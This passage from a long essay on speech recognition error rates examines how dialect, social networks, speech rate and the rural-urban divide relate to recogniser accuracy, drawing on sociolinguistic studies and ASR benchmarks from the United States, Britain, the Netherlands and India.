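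Leaving out a disfluency can count as an error even when the transcript is usable. Li and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says "on the on the rise" and a recogniser that writes "on the rise". Whether this is scored as an error depends on whether the reference transcript includes the repetition.

| Reference transcript | Recogniser's output | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the on the rise | on the rise | 2 deletions in 5 words | 40% |
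| on the rise | on the on the rise | 2 insertions in 3 words | 67% |

Li and colleagues give 0.67 for their example, but the correct figure is 0.40 because they describe the longer text as the reference. Their point holds with either figure, since a listener would lose nothing with the shorter version.

Leaving repetitions out of the reference transcript can greatly raise the error rate for people who stutter. *Analysis and Tuning of a Voice Assistant System for Dysfluent Speech* (2021) scored spoken commands against the words people meant to say. The error rate for dysfluent speech was more than three times that for fluent speech, and the rate of inserted words was more than 13 times as high. One person repeated the opening sound of a command for up to 15 seconds. Scoring against the intended words makes sense for a voice assistant, which has to carry out the command, but a linguist or a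 court may want every repetition.

Some scoring rules are more lenient. The evaluation that Goldwater and colleagues used did not penalise a recogniser for leaving out fillers and broken-off words.

The reference transcript may also be wrong. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reports that human transcribers often miss repetitions. If the transcriber missed one, a recogniser that correctly wrote the word twice would be marked as making an insertion error.

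### Do rural people speak slowly?

The phonetician John Wells wrote in 1982 that rural accents everywhere might tend to be slower than urban ones, though he called this an impression. Hewlett and Rendall (1998), in *Rural versus urban accent as an influence on the rate of speech*, found no earlier test of the idea and ran one in Scotland. They compared 12 teenagers from the Orkney islands with 12 from Edinburgh, all from local families.

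| | Orkney, reading | Edinburgh, reading | Orkney, conversation | Edinburgh, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation rate (syllables per second) | 5.49 | 5.43 | 6.02 | 5.52 |
| Speaking rate (syllables per second) | 4.50 | 4.55 | 4.53 | 4.34 |
| Time spent pausing | 18.1% | 16.2% | 29.1% | 24.1% |

In conversation, the rural Orkney teenagers articulated 9% faster than the Edinburgh group but paused more, so the two groups had similar speaking rates. The pauses include fillers such as "eh" and "em", so the figures do not show whether the Orkney teenagers were silent for longer or used more fillers.

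Hewlett and Rendall report that the rural speakers' faster articulation was statistically significant, but their standard deviations are too large for a difference of half a syllable per second to be significant with 24 speakers. They may have treated each speaking turn as a separate case, which would overstate the evidence. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that rural speech is slow, but only weak evidence that it is fast.

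In the United States, the stereotype is mainly about the South, where it has some support. Clopper and Smiljanic (2015), in *Regional variation in temporal organization in American English*, recorded 60 college students from six regions reading two passages. The southerners articulated slowly and took long pauses, while the New Englanders articulated quickly and took short pauses. Students from the Midland, between the North and the South, also articulated slowly. Jacewicz, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Articulation rate across dialect, age, and gender*, found that speakers from Wisconsin articulated faster than speakers from North Carolina.

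These differences are between regions, and each region includes cities and countryside. *Regional Variation in Speech Rate in American English from YouTube Videos* (Coats, 2019) compared places of different sizes using 49,345 videos from local governments. People in larger places spoke slightly faster, and people in Mississippi, Alabama and Tennessee spoke slightly more slowly than the national average. But pace varied a great deal within small areas. The study also used YouTube's automatic captions to time the words, so recognition errors could have distorted the measured pace.

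Other results do not fit a simple contrast between slow rural speech and fast urban speech. Coats summarises the sociolinguist Tyler Kendall's interviews with 159 people, in which speakers from Texas and Ohio articulated faster than those from North Carolina and Washington, DC, even though Washington is entirely urban and Texas is usually counted as part of the South.

Pace can vary much more between individuals than between places. The thirteen men from Leicester and Bradford differed by up to 1.6 syllables per second, about three times the gap between Orkney and Edinburgh. Pace is partly a personal trait, since *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production by bilingual talkers* reports that people who speak their first language fast also tend to speak their second fast.

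Even where the stereotype holds, it doesn't explain a region's higher error rate. Slower speech usually makes recognition easier, so it should have helped the southerners in Saha and colleagues' test, who had slightly more errors than speakers from other regions. Some older studies found that very slow speech can raise error rates, but a slight regional difference in pace is unlikely to have that effect. Southern vowels are a more plausible cause of the extra errors.

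### Reading aloud and talking to a stranger

Differences in speaking rate between groups can depend on the task. Jacewicz and colleagues found that young adults read faster than older ones in both Wisconsin and North Carolina, but in informal talk the age difference appeared only in Wisconsin. Kendall found that people speak more slowly and pause more when reading than in interviews. A person who seldom reads aloud might therefore seem slow or hesitant in a reading test but talk normally at home.

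Clopper and Smiljanic chose college students partly to limit differences in reading skill, which are larger among children and older adults. Their southerners were practised readers, so poor reading is unlikely to explain their slower pace. In Scotland, the rural and urban teenagers read at almost the same rate, but most people that age still read regularly at school. Neither result covers adults who left school early.

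None of these studies measured anxiety, so it is harder to tell whether nerves affect the results. Hewlett and Rendall cite an earlier study that found no effect of emotional state on speech rate, though it did not test speech recognition. A familiar interviewer may still make a difference. The interviewer in the Scottish study came from Orkney, so the island teenagers, unlike the Edinburgh teenagers, were talking to someone with their own accent. That might be why the two groups' articulation rates differed in conversation but hardly at all in reading.

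## Why speech differs between city and countryside

Pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary can differ a great deal between town and country, though speaking speed differs little. Children pick up most of their accent and grammar from the people around them, and many features of their speech settle before adulthood. Sociolinguists, who study how speech relates to social life, therefore explain local differences mainly by who talks to whom, and partly by how people feel about the place they live in.

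### Close-knit networks

In the 1970s Lesley Milroy recorded 46 people in three working-class districts of Belfast and scored each person's ties to the neighbourhood from 0 to 5. She gave one point each for belonging to a close-knit local group, having relatives nearby, working with at least two neighbours, working with at least two neighbours of the same sex, and spending free time with workmates. People with higher scores used the local forms of several vowels and consonants more often. Milroy argued that in a dense network, where a person's friends also know each other, everyone hears the same forms and notices anybody who departs from them. In a looser network, people hear other forms from acquaintances elsewhere and meet less resistance when they adopt them.

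Villages are likely to have dense social networks, because neighbours may also be relatives and workmates. Springville (a pseudonym), a farming village in east-central Texas, has had 150 to 170 inhabitants since the mid-20th century. In *The Interaction of Transmission and Diffusion in the Spread of Linguistic Forms*, Cukor-Avila and Bailey (2011) describe the village's general store, where people of all ages and races bought food, cashed cheques and stayed to talk.

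But Milroy found dense social networks in a city, and a village can lose its own when people start to work, shop and study elsewhere. Springville's store closed in 2004, and no other meeting place replaced it.

### Contact and levelling

When speakers of different varieties mix, local features tend to disappear, which is called dialect levelling. Adults adjust their speech somewhat, but children do most of the levelling, and only if they meet each other. Paul Kerswill and Ann Williams studied Milton Keynes, an English new town settled by people from elsewhere. The first children to grow up there saw each other at school every day and already shared many pronunciations. Dodsworth (2013), in *Retreat from the Southern Vowel Shift in Raleigh, NC*, contrasts Milton Keynes with two communities in northern Norway that still had no common dialect 200 years after settlers arrived from the east. People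 there lived on isolated farms, and some families had kept their ties with the east.

Levelled speech can still be quite different from the standard. Working-class children in Milton Keynes mostly used non-standard grammar and pronunciation, unlike their middle-class peers. A place can therefore lose its old dialect and still have speech that differs from what a recogniser was trained on.

Everyday travel also brings people in the countryside into contact with other accents. Cheshire (2013), summarising an article by the sociolinguist David Britain, gives the example of people who drive to a shopping centre instead of using the local grocery. Such travel affects rural areas most, because it brings people with traditional rural accents into contact with middle-class urban accents, while townspeople have less reason to leave town to shop.

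### The gravity model

New forms often reach large towns before small ones. In the 1970s Peter Trudgill borrowed a formula from geography to predict their route and applied it to changes in Norway and in East Anglia, in eastern England. Burridge, in a mathematical study of dialect areas, gives the core of the model: to estimate how strongly two places interact, multiply their populations and divide by the distance squared. Trudgill's full formula for the influence of place i on place j is

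I = s · (Pᵢ · Pⱼ / d²) · Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Pⱼ)

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the populations, d is the distance and s reflects how similar the two dialects already are. The last fraction divides the interaction between the two places, so the larger one has more influence on the smaller one than the reverse.

Take a city of 1,000,000 people, a town of 50,000 that is 40 km away, and a village of 500 halfway between them. With populations in thousands and s set to 1, the formula gives these values:

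| Influence | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City on town | (1,000 × 50 / 40²) × 1,000 / 1,050 | 29.8 |
| City on village | (1,000 × 0.5 / 20²) × 1,000 / 1,000.5 | 1.25 |
| Town on village | (50 × 0.5 / 20²) × 50 / 50.5 | 0.06 |
| Village on city | (1,000 × 0.5 / 20²) × 0.5 / 1,000.5 | 0.0006 |

The city has about 24 times as much influence on the town as on the village, although the village is half as far away. A new form from the city should therefore become established in the town before it reaches the village.

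This prediction depends on counting each settlement's total contact with the city. Per thousand inhabitants, the city's influence is about 0.6 for the town and 2.5 for the village, so the average villager should have about four times as much contact with the city as the average townsperson. The village would lag behind only if a new form needed a large total number of contacts to take hold, and nothing in the formula explains why it would.

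### Where the model fails

Some changes have followed the predicted route from city to countryside. In Texas, "be like" as a way of introducing speech ("she was like, no way") seems to have spread this way. Others have spread the opposite way. In *Some patterns of linguistic diffusion*, Bailey, Wikle and colleagues (1993) used a random telephone survey of Oklahoma and found that "fixin to", meaning "about to", had spread from the countryside into the cities.

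A national border can also stop a change. Windsor, in Canada, lies across the river from Detroit, so the model predicts a very strong American influence. But Charles Boberg found that Detroit's distinctive vowels had not spread to Windsor.

*A Dialectometric View of Linguistic "Gravity"* (Nerbonne, van Gemert and Heeringa, 2005) reports that tests on single features have had differing results, and proposes measuring the overall difference between dialects instead. Studies of this kind find that neighbouring places sound more alike, but the difference grows more and more slowly with distance, which doesn't fit an inverse-square law well. Population size also seems to have a different effect from the one Trudgill predicted.

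Another weakness is that population and distance can stay the same while contact changes. Springville, about 20 minutes by car from a city of more than 100,000 people, has hardly changed in size since the middle of the last century, but the city's influence on its speech has grown a great deal.

### The Southern Vowel Shift in Raleigh and Texas

The Southern Vowel Shift, a change in southern American speech that moves "bait" towards "bite" and makes recognition errors more likely, may have begun only in the late 19th century. It spread further after the Second World War, while small southern towns were growing into cities. *Urbanization and the evolution of Southern American English* (Tillery and Bailey, 2009) notes that southern speech has nonetheless long been known as a conservative variety that rural isolation had preserved. People often think that cities are wearing it away.

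Raleigh, the capital of North Carolina, shows how fast a city can lose its regional accent. From the early 1960s, Research Triangle Park, a nearby technology centre, attracted thousands of professionals from the northern states. Dodsworth and Kohn (2012), in *Urban rejection of the vernacular*, interviewed 59 white-collar natives of the city from three generations. All five vowels they measured moved away from their southern pronunciation, and the change began with the first generation to grow up among the newcomers' children.

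Dodsworth's 2013 study extended this to 108 people and about 23,000 vowels. Among those born before about 1950, the average starting points of the vowels in "bait" and "bet" had changed places. By the mid-1980s, the southern features had almost disappeared from the speech of people growing up in the city. Year of birth was the strongest social predictor for every vowel. Professionals had moved further from the southern pronunciation than blue-collar speakers on three of the five vowels, but the sample had 85 professionals and only nine blue-collar speakers. These trends come from comparing older and younger people, so they depend on accents changing little in adulthood.

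If contact with northerners caused the change, people from the northern suburbs, where most newcomers settled, should have lost the southern vowels first. Their vowels were the least southern on average, but the effect of neighbourhood was statistically significant only for the vowel in "bet". The test was weak because it covered only 48 people, 32 from the city centre and six from the northern suburbs.

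Dodsworth (2014), in *Network Embeddedness and the Retreat from Southern Vowels in Raleigh*, used schools to measure contact more directly. The study took 140 white speakers born between 1923 and 1993 and linked any two who had attended the same school. It then removed weakly connected speakers step by step to find the most tightly connected groups. Speakers in those groups had moved furthest from the southern system on three of the five vowels, after allowing for age, sex and occupation.

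This looks like the opposite of Milroy's result, since in Belfast the best-connected people kept the local forms. Both results can be explained if a dense network spreads whatever forms its members use. Belfast's networks were made up of locals, while Raleigh's schools mixed local children with the children of northerners. However, in a later analysis of 160 of the Raleigh speakers, those closer to the city's old core tended to keep southern vowels, so the effect may depend on how researchers define being well connected.

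The Raleigh interviews do not include a rural comparison group, but a study of Texas does. Thomas (1997), in *A rural/metropolitan split in the speech of Texas Anglos*, combined a random survey of the state with surveys of high schools. Young white Texans in rural areas still said "night" without a glide and started the vowel of "day" low in the mouth, while those in metropolitan centres did neither. Middle-aged and older Texans showed no such difference, so the split was new. Thomas attributes it to migrants from other states, who had settled mostly in the cities, especially in the suburbs.

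North Carolina has a similar history. *Talkin' Tar Heel* (Wolfram and Reaser, 2014) describes how an office worker in Charlotte who asks someone to "mash the button" for the lift may get a condescending laugh for "talking country". Two generations earlier, this was the normal way to speak in the city.

A southern accent can persist even when a city grows rapidly. Murfreesboro, near Nashville in Tennessee, grew from about 26,000 people in 1970 to 145,000 in 2020, but it clearly does not yet sound like the North. For *The Biggest Small Town in America*, Brunet recorded 27 residents and measured 2,310 examples of the vowel in "ride" and "night". More than 60% of the examples had lost their glide. The Raleigh studies left this vowel out, so the two cities cannot be compared directly.

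### Rural and urban African American English

Rural AAE is the older form of the variety. According to eWAVE's *Rural African American Vernacular English*, an entry in an online atlas of English varieties, several million working-class people speak it in small, remote communities, mostly in the South. Black southerners took it with them to the cities, and it was the foundation of present-day AAE. Some features changed in the cities and then spread back to the countryside.

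The most detailed record of this return comes from Springville. Cukor-Avila and Bailey began recording in the area in 1986 and have gone back nearly every year, so they could follow the same people as they grew up. From 67 Black speakers they collected about 17,000 present-tense forms of "be", counting places where the verb is missing. The table shows how often these speakers used an unchanged "be", as in "they be fighting".

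| Year of birth | Unchanged "be" as a share of all present-tense forms |
|---|---|
| 1891–1930 | 1.5% |
| 1931–1960 | 2.2% |
| 1961–1978 | 4.2% |
| 1979–1990 | 6.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 5.3% |

The meaning of unchanged "be" shifted along with its frequency. Bailey, Cukor-Avila and Salinas (2022) explain in *Inheritance and Innovation in the Evolution of Rural African American English* that it was originally just another present-tense form. In later generations it came to mark habitual actions, mostly before verbs ending in "-ing".

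Parents did not simply pass this habitual "be" on to their children. Vanessa, born in 1961, probably picked it up from urban friends after leaving the village for high school. Her daughters Sheila and Brandy spent their early years mainly with Mary, born in 1913, who did not use it. Both daughters used it much less than their mother until they too went away to high school and made friends in the city. Vanessa later raised two girls born in the mid-1990s, and one of them, Tina, was already saying "Keisha be goin' with me" at six.

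The village school then began to bring outside speakers into Springville, where previously local teenagers had to leave for high school. In 1988 the school had 58 pupils and was close to shutting down. Transfer pupils from the surrounding area raised enrolment to more than 500, and Springville's own children became less than a tenth of its pupils. The school also added high school grades, so local teenagers could stay, and they now learn urban forms from classmates who travel in. "Be like" overtook "say" as a way to introduce quoted speech in Springville about a generation later than in Toronto.

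The data come from one village, and much of the detail comes from a few families. The percentages are also low, so a few talkative people could shift them. But the repeated recordings are strong evidence that contact caused the change, because individuals' speech changed when their social lives did.

In Springville, young people with urban contacts use habitual "be" most, which doesn't fit the usual picture of rural speech as "heavier" dialect. Recognisers have particular trouble with this form, so an elderly villager would encounter fewer errors of this kind, though perhaps more of other kinds.

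In Hyde County, on the North Carolina coast, Walt Wolfram and Erik Thomas found that Black residents' speech had shifted towards a form of African American English (AAE) used across regions. Older Black residents shared much of their pronunciation with their white neighbours, while younger ones had moved away from the local accent. It is harder to say how rural and urban AAE differed in earlier times, because most southern evidence on the history of AAE comes from rural or otherwise unusual communities, with little from the early cities (Carpenter 2009).

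### Local identity

People can also keep or revive a feature of speech because it marks them as local. In a classic study, *The social motivation of a sound change* (1963), William Labov examined speech on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts with many summer visitors. Some islanders began the vowels of "right" and "house" with the tongue nearer the middle of the mouth. This pronunciation had been fading but was becoming more common again, especially among people aged 31 to 45.

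Labov scored the pronunciation from 0 to 300. For the vowel of "right", islanders with positive feelings about the place averaged 63, those with neutral feelings 32 and those with negative feelings 9. The negative group had only six people, but the three groups ranked in the same order for the vowel of "house". Fishermen scored 100 and farmers only 32, so rural work did not by itself produce the island vowel.

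In Texas, dropping the glide is also linked to attitudes toward the state. Brunet cites two earlier studies in which people who valued Texas more highly were more likely to drop it. Dropping the glide became more common in the countryside, and Thomas explains this by its role as a sign of Texan identity. According to the Texas Observer's *Talking Texan*, many young Texans still use the dialect to express how they feel about life in a state that is becoming more urban.

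The effects of identity and contact on accent are hard to separate. People who love their home town may stay there and know fewer outsiders, and either their attachment or their lack of contact could explain their accent. Brunet also mentions high school graduates who planned to leave for larger cities and dropped the glide less often. They may have been avoiding a stigma, or they may already have had more friends from elsewhere. Dodsworth's 2014 paper quotes a 2004 judgement that research into the balance between contact and identity "is in its infancy". The Raleigh studies could not settle the question because they did not measure attitudes.

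### Are "urban" and "rural" the right categories?

David Britain has long argued that city and countryside are not distinct linguistic categories, because the same processes change speech in both. On this view, speech should change in much the same way in a village with many newcomers as in a city with many newcomers. His *'Rural' and 'Urban' in Dialectology* examines both the ideologies attached to city and countryside and the actual differences between them. His *Countering the urbanist agenda in variationist sociolinguistics* approaches the subject through dialect contact and demographic change.

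Britain (2016) links the problem to two ways of thinking about movement. One treats the world as a set of fixed, bounded places, and the other starts from mobility. Dialectologists who think in the first way tend to look for the true local dialect among people who have never moved, and to regard newcomers as a disturbance.

For centuries people in southern England moved from the countryside to the cities, but in the past half century many have moved the other way. *Counterurbanisation, demographic churn and the erosion of traditional dialect in southern England* (Britain, 2018) links these moves to the loss of traditional rural speech. In East Anglia, which is largely rural, the best-known local features have declined dramatically, according to a chapter summary on the publisher John Benjamins' page for Britain. In Texas, by contrast, newcomers settled in the cities and the countryside kept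 the older accent. Contact with newcomers explains both cases, while a rule that rural areas preserve dialect would explain only Texas.

Britain has city dialects as well. Newcastle has its own pronouns, verbs and vowels, which cause thousands of recognition errors, and Belfast's working-class districts kept their local forms. Levelling occurs in these cities too, but it may produce a regional variety rather than the national standard. Dominic Watt found younger people in Newcastle moving towards vowels common across northern England.

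In the 2020 study, recognisers made fewer errors in rural Humboldt County, California, than in any of the other places. This may be because English speakers settled California fairly late and came from many regions, so its rural speech has probably never differed much from its urban speech, though this is a guess.

Li and colleagues use the label "rural" loosely. They apply it to Valdosta, Georgia, a city of about 55,000 people that has a university and is the centre of its own metropolitan area. Whisper's slightly lower error rate there than in Atlanta is therefore weak evidence about rural speech.

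The labels "urban" and "rural" can still help predict how people speak, even if, as Britain argues, they don't explain the differences. If newcomers mostly settle in cities, as in Texas, young people in rural areas will have the stronger local accents. The prediction will fail in countries or periods where people move differently.

### What officials count as rural

Official definitions add to the confusion, because governments draw the line in different ways.

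| Definition | What counts as rural |
|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, 2010 | anywhere outside built-up areas of at least 2,500 people |
| US Census Bureau, 2020 | anywhere outside built-up areas of at least 5,000 people or 2,000 homes |
| England and Wales, 2011 | settlements with fewer than 10,000 people |
| Netherlands | neighbourhoods with fewer than 500 addresses per square kilometre nearby |
| India, 2011 | places without a town government, unless they have at least 5,000 people, 400 people per square kilometre and 75% of male workers outside farming |

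A town of 7,000 could count as urban in the United States and rural in England. American researchers often classify whole counties as metropolitan or non-metropolitan, based partly on how many residents commute to a city. A village like Springville, 20 minutes from a large city, could easily fall within a metropolitan county.

Most of these rules are based on counts of people or buildings. India's also uses work, and the American county system uses commuting, which is closer to what a sociolinguist wants to know. None of them records how many residents grew up elsewhere, where children go to school or how often people talk to outsiders.

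### The old man in the village

Many ideas about rural speech come from surveys that looked for the most traditional speakers. Linguists later nicknamed these speakers NORMs, for non-mobile older rural males. The Survey of English Dialects, which ran from 1950 to 1961, visited 313 places, most of them villages. Its fieldworkers preferred people over 60 who had worked on the land and seldom been away. This was a sensible way to record words and sounds before they disappeared, but it left out most people in the same villages.

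Wolfram and Schilling (2015) trace large-scale surveys in the United States back to the Linguistic Atlas of the United States and Canada, which began in 1931. The later *Atlas of North American English* (2006) instead took its speakers from urbanised areas. Comparing an older rural survey with a recent urban one would mix the effect of place with those of age, sex, mobility and date. The comparison could show a large difference between city and country even if people of the same age and background spoke alike in both.

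If a speech recognition test uses elderly people who have never moved to represent the countryside and students to represent the city, the gap in error rates it finds will probably be larger than the gap between rural and urban people in general.

### What this predicts for error rates

If social networks and contact shape speech, error rates should depend more on a speaker's isolation, age and mobility than on whether they live in a rural area. The recogniser could be much more accurate for one person than for another from the same village if one commutes to a city and the other has always worked on a local farm. People who moved to the village from the suburbs should have fewer errors than either, if the recogniser handles suburban speech well.

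The Texas evidence suggests that a recogniser should do about equally badly with older white Texans from the city and the country, because they had the same local vowels. Among the young, it should do better with people from the cities. A test that averaged over all ages would show a small gap between city and country, but not that the gap comes from younger speakers. In southern England, where newcomers have moved into the villages, a recogniser could make more errors in an old working-class district of a city than in the surrounding countryside.

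The effect of age on recognition errors should differ between places. In Raleigh, the oldest people have the most local features, so recognisers should make the most errors on their speech. In Springville, younger people use habitual "be" more than their great-grandparents, so that feature should cause more errors for them. Older voices may also be harder to recognise for physical reasons, which a fair test would have to separate from dialect.

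The results so far neither confirm nor rule out these predictions. In the uneven Newcastle sample, age did not significantly predict the number of dialect errors. The Princeville and Valdosta tests compared places but did not report error rates by how much speakers had moved or travelled. Researchers could test the predictions by asking speakers where they went to school, where they work and whom they talk to most, then comparing error rates within and between towns.

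## Regional and rural error rates in the Netherlands, Britain and India

If dialect levelling has weakened local speech, error rates should vary more by region among older people than among young people. This can be tested with a Dutch collection of recordings that covers three age groups from the same regions. In 2021, *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* used the collection to test a pipeline recogniser trained on 483 hours of speech from all over the Netherlands. The system is out of date, but the pattern in its errors is still relevant.

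### Older and younger speakers in the Netherlands

The speakers were children aged 7 to 11, teenagers aged 12 to 16 and adults over 65. The table gives the WER when they read aloud. There were no children from the West.

| Age group | West | Transitional | North | South | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | – | 33.2% | 38.2% | 34.8% | 5.0 points |
| Teenagers | 19.3% | 22.9% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 6.1 points |
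| Older adults | 20.8% | 23.7% | 17.0% | 35.7% | 18.7 points |

In read speech, error rates varied three times as much between regions among older adults as among teenagers, as expected from dialect levelling. When the same people talked to a computer, the regional spread was 1.5 percentage points for children, 8.4 for teenagers and 17.9 for older adults.

The evidence on accents comes from differences in error rates between regions rather than from an age group's overall error rate. Children had the most errors in almost every region, probably because their voices differ so much from the adult voices in the training data. The paper concludes that older people were recognised worse than children, but its tables contradict this.

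*Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition* (Feng, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with a newer pipeline and an encoder-decoder model. On read speech, the spread across the four regions was about 12 points among older adults with both systems, compared with 2 to 4 points among teenagers. The paper's summary table instead shows the largest spread among teenagers, because it also includes Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

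The age difference comes almost entirely from the South. Without that region, the spread among older adults falls to between 5.5 and 6.7 points on the three systems, not far above the figure for teenagers. The southern group had only 16 older adults, so a few unusual voices could have raised its average. The researchers listened to some of the older speakers with error rates above 50% and found that they did not articulate very clearly, possibly because of their age. Chance differences can also be large in groups of this size. Among southern children, for example, girls had an error rate 10 to 12 points higher than boys, a difference that dialect is unlikely to explain.

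Still, accent is a plausible cause, given the errors on the consonant that southerners pronounce differently. Living in the countryside is a less plausible cause, because older speakers in the North had the lowest error rate in the country, even though the North is much more thinly populated than the West, which has the largest cities. Neither study recorded whether people lived in a town or a village.

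Flanders does not fit the simple version of the levelling argument. Older Flemish adults had the lowest WER, at 29.9%, compared with 40.5% for teenagers and 52.1% for children. All the training speech came from the Netherlands. Levelling may have moved young Flemish people towards a Belgian way of speaking rather than the Dutch one, and so further from the training data, but neither paper tests this.

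### How much pronunciation explains

Feng and colleagues also tried to find out which sounds caused the gaps. They used a pronunciation dictionary to convert the reference transcripts and the recognizer's output into speech sounds, then calculated an error rate for each sound and listed the five worst for each group. The lists were very similar for men and women and for the four Dutch regions. The researchers concluded that pronunciation explains only a fraction of the gaps, and suggested pitch, pace, intonation and word choice as other possible causes.

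This comparison cannot support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a recogniser gets "h" wrong 20% of the time in the North and 40% of the time in the South. "H" could still head both lists, even though it contributes to the gap. Several of the sounds on the lists are rare in Dutch, so the systems had few examples to learn from and did badly on them with everyone. The method also relies on a dictionary with one standard pronunciation per word, so it never records how a speaker actually said the word. The lists do show that most groups have trouble with the same sounds. They are compatible with the Newcastle finding that particular vowels lead to particular wrong words. Feng and colleagues themselves trace the gap for Flanders to pronunciation, because two diphthongs stood out there.

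The same paper tested Mandarin read aloud by 78 people from seven accent regions of China, counting wrong characters instead of wrong words. The pipeline system's error rate ranged from 2.4% for speakers from Jiangxi to 5.1% for those from Fujian. People in both provinces traditionally speak a Chinese language other than Mandarin, so having a different local language does not by itself lead to more errors. The rate for northerners, whose local speech is a form of Mandarin, was 3.2%.

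### British cities

In Britain, some of the highest error rates come from cities. Markl (2022), in *Language variation and algorithmic bias*, tested Amazon's and Google's British English recognisers on recordings of 102 sixteen-year-olds from nine cities in Britain and Ireland. Linguists made the recordings around 2000. Each teenager spent about a minute reading the opening of the same Cinderella story, so vocabulary and grammar could not cause the differences in error rates.

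Markl used a statistical model to adjust for gender and speech rate. The table shows how many percentage points each city's WER was above or below that of a baseline city, which was Cambridge for Amazon (WER about 11%) and London for Google (WER about 35%).

| City | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Belfast | +9.0 | +9.1 |
| Bradford | +8.8 | +0.5 |
| Liverpool | +6.0 | +2.8 |
| Newcastle | +5.3 | −0.3 |
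| London | +4.8 | baseline |
| Cardiff | +4.5 | −0.1 |
| Leeds | +1.4 | −5.1 |
| Dublin | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| Cambridge | baseline | −0.1 |

Markl reports significantly higher error rates for Belfast, Bradford, Liverpool and Newcastle on Amazon's system. On Google's system, only Belfast had a significantly higher error rate than London. Most speakers from Belfast pronounced "hair" with the vowel that southern English speakers use in "her", and for several of them the transcript had "her" instead.

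Only Belfast did badly on both systems, so a city's rank depends a good deal on the software. Google's system often left words out. One young woman from Belfast had a WER of 9% with Amazon and 60% with Google, and four-fifths of the Google errors were missing words. Results like hers may reflect how a system handles uncertain audio more than they reflect the accent.

The speakers from each city also differed in more than accent. The Bradford teenagers were bilingual in Punjabi, those from Cardiff were bilingual in Welsh, and the Londoners were of Caribbean descent. In a newer test, though, Wormald and Harrington found that among the thirteen men from Bradford and Leicester, CrisperWhisper did better with the nine of Punjabi background than with the other four. They treat this result cautiously because two of the four had unusually lax articulation.

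The two studies, together with the London man who had the highest error rate in the test by Hung and colleagues, show that a city accent can be hard for a recogniser. Neither study included anyone from the countryside, so we cannot tell from them whether a recogniser would make more or fewer errors with a farmer from County Antrim than with a teenager from Belfast.

### Telephone calls in Scotland

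Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, tested Whisper large-v3 on real calls to two organisations that help people with housing, debt and legal problems. The WER was 33.6% on calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and 22.2% on calls to a housing association in the south-east. On studio recordings of people from the British Isles reading aloud, it was 3.6%.

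Dialect could explain part of the 11-point difference between the two organisations, but so could other differences between their callers. Callers to the charity talked about a wider range of subjects, including immigration, employment and relationships. More than half of them were men, compared with about a quarter at the housing association, and recognisers often do worse with men. Fewer of the charity's callers had Scottish accents (78% against 93%), which makes a purely dialectal explanation harder to accept, although more of its advisers had them. Torgbi and colleagues also mention call quality and transcription style as possible reasons for the high error rates on calls in general. They don't report whether callers lived in towns or villages.

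### Rural and urban speakers in India

The largest test that separates rural from urban speakers comes from India. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, tested ten recognisers on the 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution. For the field recordings, they recruited 5,099 native speakers of varied ages, occupations and education levels in 356 districts. The speakers read sentences, answered questions in their own words and talked to each other by telephone. The benchmark also includes 56 hours of difficult audio from internet videos.

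Many words in these languages have more than one accepted spelling, especially words borrowed from English. The reference transcripts therefore include alternative spellings, as in *asr_eval*, with an average of 1.5 forms per word. The researchers collected the alternatives from the output of several recognisers, and annotators accepted, rejected or added to them.

The most accurate system was IndicConformer, an open model from the Indian research group AI4Bharat. Averaged over all the languages, its WER varied by less than 2 points across age groups, between rural and urban areas, and between men and women. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a higher error rate than IndicConformer for every group, and its rate was more than 5 points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates. The other systems showed little difference by schooling, so the gap cannot be due to the speakers alone.

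Whether speech was read or conversational affected error rates more than any of these characteristics did. Gemini's WER was 22% on read sentences and nearly 39% on conversations.

IndicConformer's result is good evidence that a large gap between rural and urban speakers is avoidable, but weaker evidence that rural speech is no harder to recognise. AI4Bharat, which published the model, also hosts the benchmark. The field team found the benchmark's speakers by the same procedure as for IndicVoices, an earlier collection that AI4Bharat published with the model, so rural speakers like those in the test were probably well represented in training. An average over 22 languages can also hide opposite gaps in individual languages, for instance if rural speakers had more errors than urban speakers in Tamil and fewer in Bengali.

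### From 5% to 55% between districts

IndicConformer's error rates differed far more between districts than between rural and urban speakers.

| District | State | Main official language | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharuch | Gujarat | Gujarati | 4.6% |
| Hooghly | West Bengal | Bengali | 5.4% |
| Shahjahanpur | Uttar Pradesh | Hindi | 7.7% |
| Gaya | Bihar | Hindi | 14.2% |
| Hassan | Karnataka | Kannada | 18.2% |
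| Begusarai | Bihar | Hindi | 35.0% |
| Kollam | Kerala | Malayalam | 46.7% |
| Koppal | Karnataka | Kannada | 54.9% |

Most of these comparisons are between languages as well as places. Kannada and Malayalam are Dravidian languages, with long words formed by adding many endings. A single wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error, which raises the WER even if most of the sounds are right. The system may also have had better training data for some languages than for others.

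Comparing districts within Karnataka removes much of this problem. Three northern districts had error rates of 48 to 55%, while two southern ones had 18 and 23%. Bhogale and colleagues suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has changed the Kannada of the north. That would be a dialect effect, and it doesn't match the divide between city and countryside, because Dharwad, one of the three northern districts, contains one of the state's largest cities.

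However, the district figures are based on very little speech. The field recordings of Kannada total 2.1 hours from 209 people in 22 districts, an average of fewer than ten people and six minutes per district. A wide gap between two districts could arise just because one supplied more telephone conversations and the other more read sentences. Bhogale and colleagues attribute a gap of about 20 points in Bihar to dialect, but some people there speak Maithili, which is itself one of the 22 languages, so the districts may differ in language too.

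Error rates on the benchmark also varied with the pace of speech. They were lowest at 8 to 12 written characters per second and rose steeply for slower and faster speech. At fewer than 2 characters per second, even IndicConformer had an error rate of 67.4%. Bhogale and colleagues take this to mean that recognisers fail on halting speech with long pauses.

Ordinary slow talkers are unlikely to be affected, since a clip that slow is mostly silence or drawn-out sound. It may also contain only two or three words, so one mistake produces a very high error rate. Every system did badly on the internet clips of choirs and mantras, which may include some of the slowest recordings.

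### A rural gap made by the transcribers

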